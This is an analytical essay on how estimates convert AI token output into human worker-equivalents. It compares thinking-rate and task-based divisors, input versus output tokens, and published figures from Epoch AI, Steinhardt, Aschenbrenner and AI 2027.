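# Converting AI token output into human researcher-equivalents

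## What a worker count measures and how it is calculated

A worker count is an estimate of how much human work a company could get out of its AI hardware. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, read and write text in units called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. The worker count is the number of tokens a company's chips produce in a day divided by the number of tokens that represent one person's day of work. The second number is very hard to estimate. The research organisation Epoch AI, for instance, calculated 7 million "digital workers" for OpenAI, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

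People want a worker count for several reasons. Some economic arguments hold that a shortage of labour limits growth. Companies can double their stock of AI chips in a year, which is impossible for the human population, so a workforce that runs on chips could grow far faster than any before it. Other people are mainly interested in research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the consequences of automated research, measures AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers it would take to make the same contribution. It estimates that the "AI population" could grow about 25-fold a year (2.5-fold from additional chips, tenfold from lower running costs), while human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. A worker count also helps show what a laboratory could do with its own machines on the day it had a system as capable as a professional. Stewart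 Hunter and Taylor (2024) point out in *Counting AGIs* that if such a system were expensive to run, the world would look much the same the day after. By contrast, a hundred million copies, each as productive as a typical American worker, would nearly double the full-time workforce of the United States.

### The basic calculation

Call all the chips that one company can use to run its models its fleet. The calculation is then:

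worker-equivalents = output tokens the fleet produces per day ÷ tokens per workday

An output token is one the model generates, including any reasoning the user never sees. Tokens per workday, the divisor, is the number of tokens that count as eight hours of human work. A worker-equivalent is the amount of AI work that counts as one person's eight-hour day, on tasks the AI can do.

The worked conversions below all use an invented fleet, called the example fleet, that produces 20 trillion output tokens a day. That is about 231 million tokens a second, or about 1,900 English words a day for every person alive. The size is realistic because Epoch AI's median estimate for GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, was 19 trillion a day. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) put the combined capacity of two recent types of Nvidia chip, as of late 2025, at between 500 million and 20 billion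 output tokens a second, depending on how much text the model reads for each request.

If a workday equals one million tokens, the example fleet supplies 20 million worker-equivalents. The same fleet supplies 200 million at 100,000 tokens per workday and 2 million at ten million tokens per workday. Published estimates that start from similar hardware disagree mostly because they assume different numbers of tokens per workday.

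The top of the fraction should count only output tokens, but published totals often include input tokens too. Input tokens are the text a model reads, such as the user's question, a document, code or search results. Chips process them in parallel, whereas they generate output tokens one after another. Chips can also store the intermediate results for text a model has already read, so reusing a cached input token takes much less computation. Google reported 1.2 billion tokens a second across its platforms, a figure that Epoch AI thinks very likely includes both input and output. With eight input tokens for every output token, a common ratio for general use, only about 130 million of those would be output, and a worker count based on the full total would be nine times too high. Coding agents reread long files at every step, so a typical ratio for them is 25 to 1, which would make the count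 26 times too high. Epoch AI was reassured that its figure for GPT-5 was similar to Google's 35 trillion tokens a day, but Google's figure covers all tokens processed, and its output may have been nearer 4 trillion.

### Copies, speed and worker-equivalents

Forecasts of AI labour tend to run three quantities together. The number of copies is how many instances of a model are running at the same moment. Speed is how fast each copy gets through work compared with a person. The number of worker-equivalents combines the two:

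worker-equivalents = copies × speed × (hours run per day ÷ 8)

In eight hours, 1,000 AI copies working at ten times human speed do as much work as 10,000 copies working at human speed, and as much as 10,000 people. Headlines of "1,000 AI workers" and "10,000 AI workers" could therefore describe the same amount of work.

The example fleet shows how this fits with the basic formula. If a person's workday equals one million tokens, human speed is about 35 tokens a second over eight hours, which is roughly the lowest speed that Epoch AI thinks chatbot users will accept. If each copy generates 35 tokens a second, the fleet runs about 6.6 million copies at once. Each copy does three workdays' worth of work in 24 hours, which gives 20 million worker-equivalents. If each copy generated 350 tokens a second and the fleet's total output stayed the same, there would be 660,000 copies at ten times human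 speed, and still 20 million worker-equivalents.

The number of copies and their tokens per second are physical facts about the fleet that its owner could measure directly, but "human speed" depends on the chosen divisor. With a divisor of 100,000 tokens, the copy that generates 35 tokens a second counts as a worker at ten times human speed, and a different divisor would change that figure without any change to the machine.

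Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, states the number of AI copies and their speed separately. *The Adolescence of Technology* describes millions of instances of a future model, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. One million such copies would amount to between 10 and 100 million people working at the same time. *Situational Awareness* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, is easier to misread because it uses the figure of 100 million in two different ways. Its chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* first estimates that the fleets of 2027 could run perhaps 100 million "human-researcher-equivalents". A few paragraphs later, after assuming further gains in speed, Aschenbrenner expects 100 million automated researchers each working at 100 times human speed. That is equivalent to 10 billion people, 100 times his first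 estimate.

A company also can't always run fewer copies at higher speed without losing total output. Chips serve many requests together, because loading the model's weights from memory takes the same time for one request as for hundreds. In Epoch AI's simplified model of a rack of 72 chips, before corrections for real hardware, total output stops rising at around 870 simultaneous requests of moderate length. Above that number, halving the requests doubles the speed of each, so total output stays the same. Below it, total output falls. By the same formula, cutting the requests from 870 to 87 would speed each one up by less than 50% and reduce the rack's total output about sevenfold.

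Equal worker counts can also differ in usefulness, because fast copies finish a long chain of dependent steps sooner, which matters for a proof or a difficult bug. Speed helps little when the work consists of waiting, and Amodei adds that the response time of the physical world or of other software may limit fast copies.

### The working-hours convention

An AI copy that runs continuously at human speed does three eight-hour workdays in one calendar day. Over a year the ratio is larger because people also take weekends and holidays. A year has 8,760 hours and a working year has about 2,000, so a year of continuous running equals about 4.4 working years.

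The basic formula divides 24 hours of output by eight hours of work, so it already includes the factor of three. Multiplying by three again would count the extra hours twice. Other estimates divide the fleet's tokens per second by a person's tokens per second, which gives the equivalent number of people working 24 hours a day. Aschenbrenner's 100 million appears to be this kind of estimate. He assumes that people think at 100 tokens a minute and that his AI researchers run day and night, so his figure would equal 300 million workers on an eight-hour day.

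Authors seldom state which convention they use, and the choice can distort their comparisons. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes blog, 2022) assumes that training the first human-level system would take 10^30 operations and running it would take 10^14 operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run the system for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Karnofsky treated this as several hundred million copies running for a year and compared them with the world's working-age population, of which they would be about 5 to 10%. But the copies would run continuously, whereas people work only some of the hours in a year. Converted into human working years, the same computing power would match more than a quarter of the working-age population.

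### Capacity on tasks the AI can already do

Twenty million worker-equivalents means that the fleet could do as much in a day as 20 million people would, on tasks that its models can already perform. The company could not necessarily fill 20 million jobs, because a job includes many tasks and Epoch AI notes that people can do many things that present models cannot, however much computing power they use. If a model can do 70% of a job, a person still has to do the other 30%, and that person's speed limits how fast the whole job gets done. A worker count should therefore not be read as a forecast of redundancies.

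The capacity may also already be in use. If a fleet produces 20 trillion tokens a day for its users, its owner could move all of it to other work only by turning those users away. A researcher-equivalent is the amount of AI work that advances research as much as one more human researcher would, and an additional worker who performs research tasks may advance it by less.

### Dividing by the computing power of a brain

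An older method doesn't use tokens. It divides the operations per second that a fleet of chips can perform by the number a human brain is thought to need. In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI's chips for running models can do about 10^25 operations a day, or 1.16 × 10^20 a second. If a brain needs 10^15 operations a second, that is enough for roughly 115,000 brains.

Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and says it is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only about 60 or 70 times as large. The calculation also assumes that the brains work around the clock. Counted in eight-hour days, they come to about 350,000 worker-equivalents, which reduces the gap to a factor of 20.

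The weak point is the figure for the brain, which comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used several methods. One method counted the operations needed to imitate the brain's mechanisms in enough detail. Another scaled up from parts such as the retina, whose function computers can already approximate, and a third derived an upper limit from the brain's energy use. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough, found anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible, and put the probability that more than 10^21 are needed at less than 10%. Across the plausible range, the fleet in Epoch AI's example could run anywhere from 11.6 million brains down to about 1,200, and at 10^21 operations a second per brain it could not run even one.

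Even an exact figure would not settle the count, because Carlsmith asked how much computing power would suffice given the right software, which may be very hard to create. He explicitly did not offer 10^15 as a unique equivalent of the brain. Existing software uses quite different amounts. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so a copy generating 35 tokens a second uses between 50 and 300 times less than Carlsmith's central figure. He also assumed ample memory and bandwidth, but the speed at which chips can move data often limits how fast a model generates output tokens.

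Dividing by tokens avoids estimates about the brain but requires deciding how many tokens equal a day of human work. One approach takes the rate at which people speak, read or think in words and converts eight hours at that rate into tokens. Another starts from tasks that take a skilled person a known time, counts the tokens a model uses to complete them, and scales the result up to a workday. The most direct and most laborious approach is to give people and AI systems the same work and measure how many tokens the AI needs to match the people's results.

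## Matching human speaking, reading and thinking rates

The quickest way to choose tokens per workday is to assume that one token of model output is worth one token of human thought. The divisor is then:

tokens per workday = words per minute × tokens per word × 480 minutes

OpenAI suggests a ratio of four tokens to three English words. The formula does not depend on the task or the quality of the output, so anyone who knows how many tokens a fleet produces can use it. It also works for models that nobody has built yet. But people handle words at very different rates depending on what they are doing, and the rate of silent thought, which matters most, is the hardest to measure.

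### Steinhardt's 500 tokens a minute

In 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, forecast what a language model of 2030, which he named GPT2030, would be able to do. To compare its speed with a person's, he considered five human rates, including speaking, at about 160 words a minute, and reading, at about 300, both from a 2009 paper by the psychologists Rayner and Clifton. People can follow recorded speech at two to three times its normal speed, which puts listening at about 400 words a minute.

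The other two rates are for thinking. People often think a few words at a time rather than in complete sentences, and Steinhardt gives a rate of 380 words a minute for this. Spelling the same thoughts out in full sentences takes about 11 times as many words, or roughly 4,200 for each minute of thinking.

He chose 380 words a minute because most of the rates fall between 300 and 400. At four tokens to three words, that is about 507 tokens a minute, or 243,000 in an eight-hour day. Epoch AI later used the same rate.

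The agreement among the rates is weaker support for 380 than it looks. Reading and listening correspond to a model's input tokens, which a worker count leaves out. The remaining rates, 160, 380 and 4,200, do not cluster, so the choice of 380 rests on a single study of inner speech.

The conversion from words to tokens is also uncertain. Steinhardt suspected that a ratio of four tokens to three words was too low and that three to two, or even two to one, might be more realistic. At two tokens per word, 380 words a minute would come to 365,000 tokens per workday, and worker counts based on the workday figure would fall by a third.

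### How psychologists measure inner speech

Steinhardt took both thinking rates from Korba's *The Rate of Inner Speech*, which he dates to 2016 but which appeared in 1990. Korba (1990) gave people verbal problems to solve silently and recorded the faint electrical activity of their speech muscles. The participants reported the words they had used in their heads, then expanded them into a full statement of how they had reached each answer. The expanded version was equivalent to speaking at more than 4,000 words a minute.

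The figure of 4,000 words a minute comes from dividing the length of an explanation that someone gave afterwards by the time they had taken to solve the problem. Nobody in the experiment recited words at that rate, even silently. For example, a person who saw the answer to a puzzle in one second and needed 70 words to explain it would have a rate of 4,200 words a minute. The result depends on how thoroughly participants chose to explain their answers, and they may have added reasoning that did not occur to them while solving the problem.

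The short-form count also relies on self-report, but Korba had a partial check on it. Muscle activity correlated with the number of words people reported using, and more strongly when they were solving simple problems quickly. Those conditions are a poor match for skilled work, much of which consists of slow, hard problems.

Later researchers asked people to say whole sentences in their heads and found rates close to ordinary speech. Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016), in *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, had 20 adults produce the first sentence that came to mind, sometimes silently and sometimes aloud, and time themselves. Silent sentences were only slightly faster. Brock (2008), in *The Rate of Inner Speech*, a master's thesis with the same title as Korba's paper, used a similar task, with participants pressing a key at the start and end of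 each utterance. The two rates did not differ significantly on average, and some people were faster aloud. Results for counting were similar. In *Dissociable pupil-linked arousal during overt and inner speech*, people who counted quickly aloud also counted quickly in their heads, and participants got further when counting silently in only one of three experiments.

These findings don't necessarily contradict Korba, because inner speech takes more than one form. *The ConDialInt Model* (Grandchamp, Rapin and colleagues, 2019) describes a range from expanded inner speech, which has sounds and grammar much like speech aloud, to a condensed form that keeps little more than the meaning. *What the neurocognitive study of inner language reveals about our inner space* (Loevenbruck, 2018) recounts how the French philosopher Victor Egger explained the condensed form in 1881. His reasons were that an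 inner speaker doesn't have to move the tongue or stop for breath, and has no listener who needs clear pronunciation or background information.

A person silently rehearsing a lecture probably goes through words at about talking speed, whereas someone solving a small puzzle may need only a few key words. The figure of 380 words a minute describes the second case. Using it for a whole working day assumes that people think in a few key words for eight hours without slowing down.

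### What each rate gives for the example fleet

Two other rates give larger worker counts than any of Steinhardt's. One is the number of words people actually produce in a day, which Thompson (2026), an AI commentator who tracks the output of the large laboratories, puts at about 16,000. He traces the number to a 2007 study by Mehl and colleagues, which estimated that people speak about 16,000 words a day. A 2024 replication with 2,197 participants lowered that estimate to about 13,000, and Thompson adds 3,000 for typing and other writing, for a total of about 16,000.

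At 160 words a minute, 16,000 words take 100 minutes to say. This divisor is about a fifth of the one for eight hours of continuous speech because people are silent for most of the day. It also includes evenings and conversations at home, so it doesn't describe a workday. Thompson uses it for a different purpose, to compare the text that AI models produce with the text that humanity produces. He puts humanity's total at 176 trillion tokens a day and notes that this excludes thinking. The example fleet would produce about 11% as much.

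Aschenbrenner's estimate of 100 million researchers is based on the other rate, 100 tokens (75 words) a minute. That is less than half the speed at which people talk and a fifth of Steinhardt's rate. At 100 tokens a minute, 100 million researchers thinking day and night would produce 14.4 trillion tokens a day. At Steinhardt's rate, that would be the output of 20 million researchers.

The table converts the example fleet's 20 trillion output tokens a day at each rate. All rows except the first assume eight hours of continuous activity.

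| Human rate | Tokens per workday | Worker-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken and written in a whole day (16,000) | 21,000 | 940 million |
| Aschenbrenner's thinking rate (75 words a minute) | 48,000 | 417 million |
| Speech (160 words a minute) | 102,000 | 195 million |
| Reading (300 words a minute) | 192,000 | 104 million |
| Short-form inner speech (380 words a minute) | 243,000 | 82 million |
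| Thought spelled out in sentences (4,200 words a minute) | 2.7 million | 7.4 million |

The largest count is more than 120 times the smallest. Most of that spread comes from the top and bottom rows, which are both obviously flawed measures of working thought. The counts for speech and short-form inner speech differ by a factor of only 2.4.

### Steinhardt's years of work

Steinhardt used his rate to estimate how much work an AI company could do with the chips it had used to train a model. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took 3.1 × 10^23 operations, and producing one token with it takes 3.5 × 10^11. The computing power used for training could therefore have produced about 9 × 10^11 tokens. A person thinking at 500 tokens a minute would need about 1.8 billion minutes, or 3,400 years, to think that many.

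Steinhardt calls these years of work, but they are years of thinking around the clock. In working years, the total would be about 15,000.

To project the figure to 2030, Steinhardt combined published forecasts of training runs and settled on 10^28 operations, about 33,000 times as many as for GPT-3. Under a widely used rule for dividing training computation between a larger model and more data, the computation needed to produce a token grows only with the square root of the training computation. The number of tokens that the training chips could produce therefore grows by the same square root, about 180-fold, which raises the figure from 3,400 years to 620,000. Steinhardt then multiplied this by four, to 2.5 million years, because OpenAI had made GPT-3 about four times larger than was ideal for the computation used to train it.

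Steinhardt then allowed for developers running short of training text and arrived at 1.8 million years, with an interquartile range of 400,000 to 10 million. The central estimate is equivalent to about 7.9 million working years. He thought the organisation might increase the amount of work roughly tenfold by running the model on more chips than it had used for training.

Steinhardt used the same method to check Karnofsky's estimate, which he quotes as 100 million copies running for a year. Karnofsky's training run was a hundred times as large as Steinhardt's, so the square-root rule would raise 1.8 million years to 18 million. Steinhardt judged 100 million a bit high.

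Steinhardt also expected each copy to run at about five times human speed, with a range from half to 20 times. The 1.8 million years of work would then take 2.4 months. The company could get results sooner by spreading each copy over more chips, but this would reduce total output. In Steinhardt's formula, one copy that runs k² times faster replaces k³ ordinary copies. With k = 5, each copy would run 25 times faster, or 125 times human speed, and total output would fall to a fifth. Each copy would finish a year's work in about three days. Steinhardt expected 360,000 years of work in that time, but his formula leaves only 14,400 copies in place of 1.8 million. They would produce 14,400 years of work in three days and take 2.4 months to produce 360,000.

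### Copies and speeds in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a group of forecasters, imagines a leading company automating its own research during 2027. In the supplementary *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimates how many AI researchers the company could run, assuming it uses 6% of its computing power for them. For the first quarter of 2027, he estimates 300,000 copies, each generating 230 tokens a second. Together they would produce 69 million tokens a second, or about 6 trillion a day, which is 30% of the example fleet's output.

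Dean describes 500 words a second as 50 times human thinking speed, which implies that a person thinks at 10 words a second. That is 600 words a minute, well above Steinhardt's 380. By this standard, a copy that generates 230 tokens a second works at about 17 times human speed, and Dean gives a rounded average of 20 for the year. The 300,000 copies therefore do the work of 5 to 6 million people who think around the clock.

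The same copies are equivalent to about 16 million people working eight-hour days at 600 words a minute, or about 25 million at 380. The scenario's fourfold speedup in research progress for that quarter is a separate estimate.

In his summary, Dean expects about a million copies at 50 times human speed at the end of 2027, equal to 50 million people thinking continuously. For the last quarter as a whole, he estimates 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, or about 32 times human speed, which is equal to 19 million people. Rapid growth within the quarter may explain the difference, but the choice of figure changes the estimated workforce by a factor of 2.6.

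Dean also calculates how far a company could trade copies for speed on 1,000 of the specialised chips he expects it to have. The chips could run anything from 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second to 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. The fastest arrangement produces about a fifteenth as many tokens in total as the slowest. At a human rate of 380 words a minute, the same chips and model would count as 7 million workers in the slowest arrangement and 480,000 in the fastest.

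### Whether a token stands for a thought

All of these conversions assume that a model's token does as much as a token's worth of human thought. Philosophers disagree about whether even a person's inner words are thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) describes three views, which can be combined: inner speech may express thoughts, help people have them, or sometimes be a kind of thought itself. In psychologist Willem Levelt's influential theory, a speaker first forms a message that has a conceptual structure but no words, then puts it into language. If inner speech works the same way, much of the thinking happens before the words appear, and counting the words misses it.

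The comparison is closer when people use inner speech as a tool. Someone doing mental arithmetic may repeat a number silently until the next step requires it. The philosopher Wade Munroe argues that in such cases the words are a necessary part of the reasoning. A language model that writes out intermediate results before answering uses them similarly, because it can read them back at the next step.

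However, people spend much of their time thinking in ways other than inner speech. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt and his colleagues give participants a beeper that sounds at random moments. Participants note what was in their minds just before each beep, and the researchers then interview them about it in detail. Loevenbruck reports that inner speech was present in about 26% of the moments sampled, and that individuals ranged from almost none to nearly all. The other moments contained mental images, feelings, physical sensations and definite thoughts without words or symbols, although some philosophers doubt that the last kind exists. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study of 30 people in which the average was 23% and the highest individual figure was 75%.

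How people are asked about their inner speech affects how much they report. An earlier study, which simply had students describe their thoughts at each beep, found some inner monologue in 51% of them. Loevenbruck explains that questionnaires about inner experience prompt people to think in words, which leads them to overestimate how much they talk to themselves.

The divisor should not be reduced to count only the time people spend thinking in words. If that time is 26% of an eight-hour day, at 380 words a minute, the reduced divisor would be 63,000 tokens, and the example fleet would supply 316 million workers instead of 82 million. But a designer who pictures a part in her head is still working, and an AI system that replaced her would have to do that work too. If wordless thinking contributes anything to the day's results, a workday should require more tokens than the words alone suggest.

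For a person with no inner speech, a strict count of inner words would put the divisor near zero and the number of workers near infinity, even though such people can do a day's work. *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* compares 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. Those with little were worse at remembering words and judging whether words rhymed, but they switched between tasks just as well.

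Steinhardt himself pointed out that human and model words are not comparable, and that the errors run in both directions. Models are wordy, so each word conveys less. But they also produce finished text, and some text, such as code or an argument with references, takes people far longer to write than to think through.

Translation shows how large the second error can be. Suppose a translator finishes 2,400 words in a day. A model that translates directly needs about 3,200 output tokens for the same text, but the translator's day counts as 243,000 tokens under the thinking-rate divisor. If the quality is equal, the method would understate the model's capacity on this task by a factor of 76.

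Wordiness can matter almost as much. Steinhardt compared the speed of models with human shorthand, but models usually write in full sentences. He measured GPT-4 in April 2023 at 493 tokens a minute and concluded that it was about as fast as a person. If a minute of human thought takes 4,200 words to write out in full, a model that does so needs 5,600 tokens, and GPT-4 would have been 11 times slower than a person. Steinhardt thought developers could train models to be less verbose, but he wasn't sure models could ever be as concise as human shorthand.

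Token use at work provides a rough check on this conversion. Dean estimates that OpenAI's internal use of its own models in 2024 came to about 800,000 tokens a day per employee. If 243,000 tokens equaled one human workday, that usage would have equaled the work of more than three additional full-time workers for every employee. Yet Dean describes the automation of research at OpenAI that year as minimal. He guessed the token figure from the company's computing budget, but it would have to be several times too high to explain the discrepancy.

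Thompson lists a more recent and more extreme case, a May 2026 report that one OpenAI employee used 603 billion tokens in 30 days, or about 20 billion a day. Most were probably input. With 25 input tokens for every output token, the typical ratio for coding agents, about 770 million a day would be output. Applying the thinking-rate divisor gives about 3,200 workers. It is hard to believe that one person directed as much useful work as 3,200 colleagues could have done, so at least in such heavy use, an AI token seems to be worth much less than a token of human thought.

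### The case for using a thinking rate anyway

The main defence of the method is that it needs no data about tasks. Steinhardt was writing in 2023 about a model of 2030. He couldn't give it tasks and count the tokens it used, but he could estimate how many tokens a company would be able to produce. Dean was in a similar position in 2025. Without some human rate, neither could have converted a number of chips into an estimate of workforce size.

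The plausible rates are also fairly close together. A workday comes to 102,000 tokens at the rate of speech and 384,000 at Dean's 600 words a minute. The example fleet therefore equals 195 million workers at the first rate and 52 million at the second, a difference of less than a factor of four. The range is narrow because it covers only uncertainty about human rates, not the larger uncertainty about how much a model achieves with each token. Reporting only this range would make the estimate seem far more certain than it is.

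Steinhardt advised readers to think of GPT2030 as a sped-up worker with an unfamiliar mix of skills rather than a sped-up human, but he still considered large differences in speed informative. If a model runs 125 times faster than a person thinks, it can finish a day's thinking in minutes on tasks within its abilities, and it would still be much faster if the estimate of the human rate were off by a factor of ten.

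The method is more reliable for comparing one fleet with another, because the human rate cancels out. Steinhardt's estimates grow from 3,400 years for GPT-3 to 1.8 million for the 2030 model, an increase of about 530-fold whether people think at 100 or 5,000 tokens a minute. This ratio describes growth in useful work only if a token from the later model accomplishes as much as one from GPT-3.

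## Counting the tokens used per completed task

A thinking rate describes people and leaves out how much a model gets done with each token. Another way to choose the divisor starts from finished work. Someone picks tasks that take a skilled person a known time, has a model complete them, counts the tokens it uses and scales the count to eight hours:

tokens per workday = tokens used on the task × (8 ÷ hours the task takes a person)

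Suppose a bookkeeper needs two hours to reconcile a set of accounts, and a model gets the same result with 300,000 tokens. An eight-hour workday is then equivalent to 1.2 million tokens, and the example fleet supplies about 17 million worker-equivalents.

This method doesn't require guessing how many tokens a human thought is worth. A wordy model uses more tokens per task, which raises the divisor. But the result holds only for work that resembles the sampled tasks, and only where the model succeeds. It also depends on which tokens are counted, a choice that can change the answer 300-fold.

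### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

Epoch AI relied partly on this method to calculate its figure of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) first estimated GPT-5's daily token output in two ways.

One estimate started from hardware. It used press reports to put OpenAI's stock of chips at the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit, with a 90% interval from 800,000 to 1.4 million. About 44% of this, or 480,000, went to running models rather than to training and experiments. Chips that run models reach only a fraction of their theoretical speed, estimated here at 5% to 30%. At that rate, the 480,000 could perform about 10^25 operations a day. If each token takes 100 to 600 billion operations, that is enough for roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

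The other estimate was based on usage. People sent ChatGPT 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier, so the team projected about 4 billion a day by September. At 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. The team added 25% for customers who connect their own software to the model, bringing the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

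Both figures may overstate output. A model performs about as many operations to read a token as to generate one, so the hardware figure covers reading as well as writing. If GPT-5 read eight tokens for each one it wrote, only a ninth of the 10 to 100 trillion would be output. The usage figure assumes 4,000 tokens per message, or about 3,000 words. That is much longer than a typical chatbot reply, so it is plausible as output only if it includes a lot of hidden reasoning.

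Denain and colleagues also used two divisors. The first is based on the human thinking rate of 380 words a minute, which makes a workday about 240,000 tokens and OpenAI's fleet equal to 80 million workers. The second is based on software tasks used by METR, a research organisation that times skilled people on tasks and then tests models on the same ones. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to one million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, so a workday is 800,000 to 8 million tokens and the fleet equals 2.4 to 24 million workers. The example fleet, which is slightly larger, equals 2.5 to 25 million.

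Denain and colleagues kept both divisors because they were unsure how many human tokens one GPT-5 token replaces, and because the ratio varies widely between tasks. GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest, but on METR's software tasks it uses three to 33 times as many. The team did not want to rely too heavily on either a one-to-one exchange or a single set of software tasks.

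Combining the two gave the median of 7 million workers. If OpenAI's output was exactly 19 trillion tokens, the low end of the 90% interval, 400,000 workers, corresponds to 48 million tokens per workday, and the high end, around 300 million workers, corresponds to 63,000.

The median is oddly low for a mixture. The task method's range of 2.4 to 24 million has a logarithmic midpoint of 7.6 million, so that method alone would give roughly the published figure. Adding a method that yields 80 million should raise the median, but the article doesn't give the weights. The abstract has "tens of millions" of digital workers, and the brain-based count of 100,000 is described as 500 times smaller, which would fit a median of 50 million. Both figures may be left over from an earlier version of the calculation.

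### Office tasks at SemiAnalysis

METR's tasks come from tests, but SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on chips and AI companies, has published some figures from ordinary office work. Its staff make heavy use of AI agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) compares the token cost of a handful of the firm's own tasks with what the same work would have cost in human labour. Staff had used agents for these tasks, which were turning spreadsheets into dashboards, drawing charts, building financial models and analysing company earnings.

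On a rough reading of their table, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 used $7 to $30 worth of tokens to do eight hours of this kind of work. Nishball and colleagues estimate that such work costs an average of $0.99 per million tokens, counting input and output together, so a workday took roughly 7 to 30 million tokens.

One public model of AI's electricity demand originally assumed about 140 million tokens per workday, at a price of $5 per million. After seeing the SemiAnalysis tasks, its author cut the central figures to about 10 million tokens and $1 per million. If the example fleet's 20 trillion tokens covered all token types, the fleet would equal 143,000 workers under the first assumption and 2 million under the second. The revised model still allows for workdays of up to about 100 million tokens, because harder work, or work that requires more background knowledge, might use far more than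 an analyst's routine tasks.

This is a big change to base on one company's account of its own work. SemiAnalysis chose the examples, did the work and judged the results, and examples chosen to show savings are unlikely to include many failures. The company also sells a subscription service on the economics of tokens.

The firm's total usage is another reason for caution. Each employee uses just under 5 billion tokens a month, or about 240 million per working day. If 7 to 30 million tokens equal one analyst's workday, every employee would be getting the work of 8 to 34 additional analysts. Much of this usage probably doesn't replace work that the firm would have paid people to do. Nishball and colleagues describe some of the tasks as things the staff could not have done before.

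The price is also uncertain. Five billion tokens at $0.99 per million cost about $5,000 a month. The firm says it spends about 30% as much on tokens as on employees' pay, which implies average pay of about $200,000 a year, a believable figure. But *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a collection of the same firm's agent sessions that contains 610 billion tokens and cost more than $3 million, or at least $4.90 per million tokens. At that price, $7 to $30 would buy only 1.4 to 6 million tokens. Some of the gap may come from Anthropic's fast mode, which costs six times the normal rate and is popular with the firm's engineers.

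### Input, cached and output tokens

A workday of 7 to 30 million tokens can't be compared directly with the example fleet's output because nearly all of those tokens are input. At each step, an agent sends the model the entire session history, including earlier commands and their results, and the model writes a short command in reply. In the sessions that Quilici and colleagues published, the median request contained 142,000 input tokens and produced 444 output tokens.

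Most of the input is text that the model has read before, so the chips can take it from the cache. Nishball and colleagues report about 300 input tokens for every output token when the firm's staff use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and say that more than 90% of the input comes from the cache. If the share is 91%, Opus 4.7's list prices reproduce their average of $0.99:

| Type of token | Share of tokens | Price per million | Share of cost |
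|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 90.7% | $0.50 | 46% |
| New input | 9.0% | $5 | 46% |
| Output | 0.3% | $25 | 8% |

If about 1 in 300 tokens is output, a workday of 7 to 30 million tokens contains about 23,000 to 100,000 output tokens. Dividing the example fleet's output by the total tokens per workday gives 0.7 to 2.9 million workers, while dividing it by the output tokens alone gives 200 to 860 million.

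Both results are wrong. The first assumes that rereading a cached token takes as much computing as writing a new one, which makes the workforce far too small. The second ignores the computing needed for reading. At these prices, reading accounts for 92% of the cost of the work, so a fleet that spent all its time generating output could not do this work.

The ratio of 300 to 1 is uncertain too. A week earlier, *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) gave SemiAnalysis's preliminary averages as 100 to 1 for Claude Code and 80 to 1 for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. At 100 to 1, the same workday would contain 69,000 to 300,000 output tokens, and a count based on output alone would fall to 67 million to 290 million workers.

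The choice between counting output tokens and total tokens also matters in formal tests. Milkweed's *Compute as People* quotes token counts from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. In an eight-hour run, an agent used about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens. If one run counted as a workday, the example fleet would equal 40 million workers by output tokens and about 680,000 by total tokens.

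Epoch AI's estimate has a similar weakness. Denain and colleagues price all of GPT-5's 100,000 to one million tokens per task at the output rate, so they seem to have counted them all as output. If some were input, each task would use fewer output tokens, and the estimated number of workers would be higher. Their method also doesn't separately account for the computing power GPT-5 needs to process input.

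### Counting chip time instead

Reading and writing both take up time on the chips, so chip time can serve as a common unit:

worker-equivalents = chip time the fleet has in a day ÷ chip time that a workday of tasks takes

Reading the input can take more chip time than writing the output. In Epoch AI's model of how a rack of 72 chips serves requests, a fully loaded rack running Kimi K2.6, a large open model, spends about 1.5 milliseconds on a request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, before corrections for real hardware. Reading takes 1 millisecond of that and writing takes half a millisecond. Reading takes longer because there are eight times as many input tokens, even though each output token takes four times as much chip time.

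Epoch AI's estimate of the output capacity of recent Nvidia chips covers a wide range because processing longer inputs leaves the chips less time to generate output. The highest estimate, 20 billion output tokens a second, assumes 8 input tokens per output token. The estimate falls to 6 billion with 25 input tokens and to 500 million with 128.

A fleet's output therefore depends on the work it is doing. If the example fleet produces 20 trillion tokens a day in general use, at 8 to 1, the same chips would produce about 6 trillion a day at 25 to 1 and half a trillion at 128 to 1. At one million output tokens per workday, the worker count would fall from 20 million to 6 million and then to 500,000.

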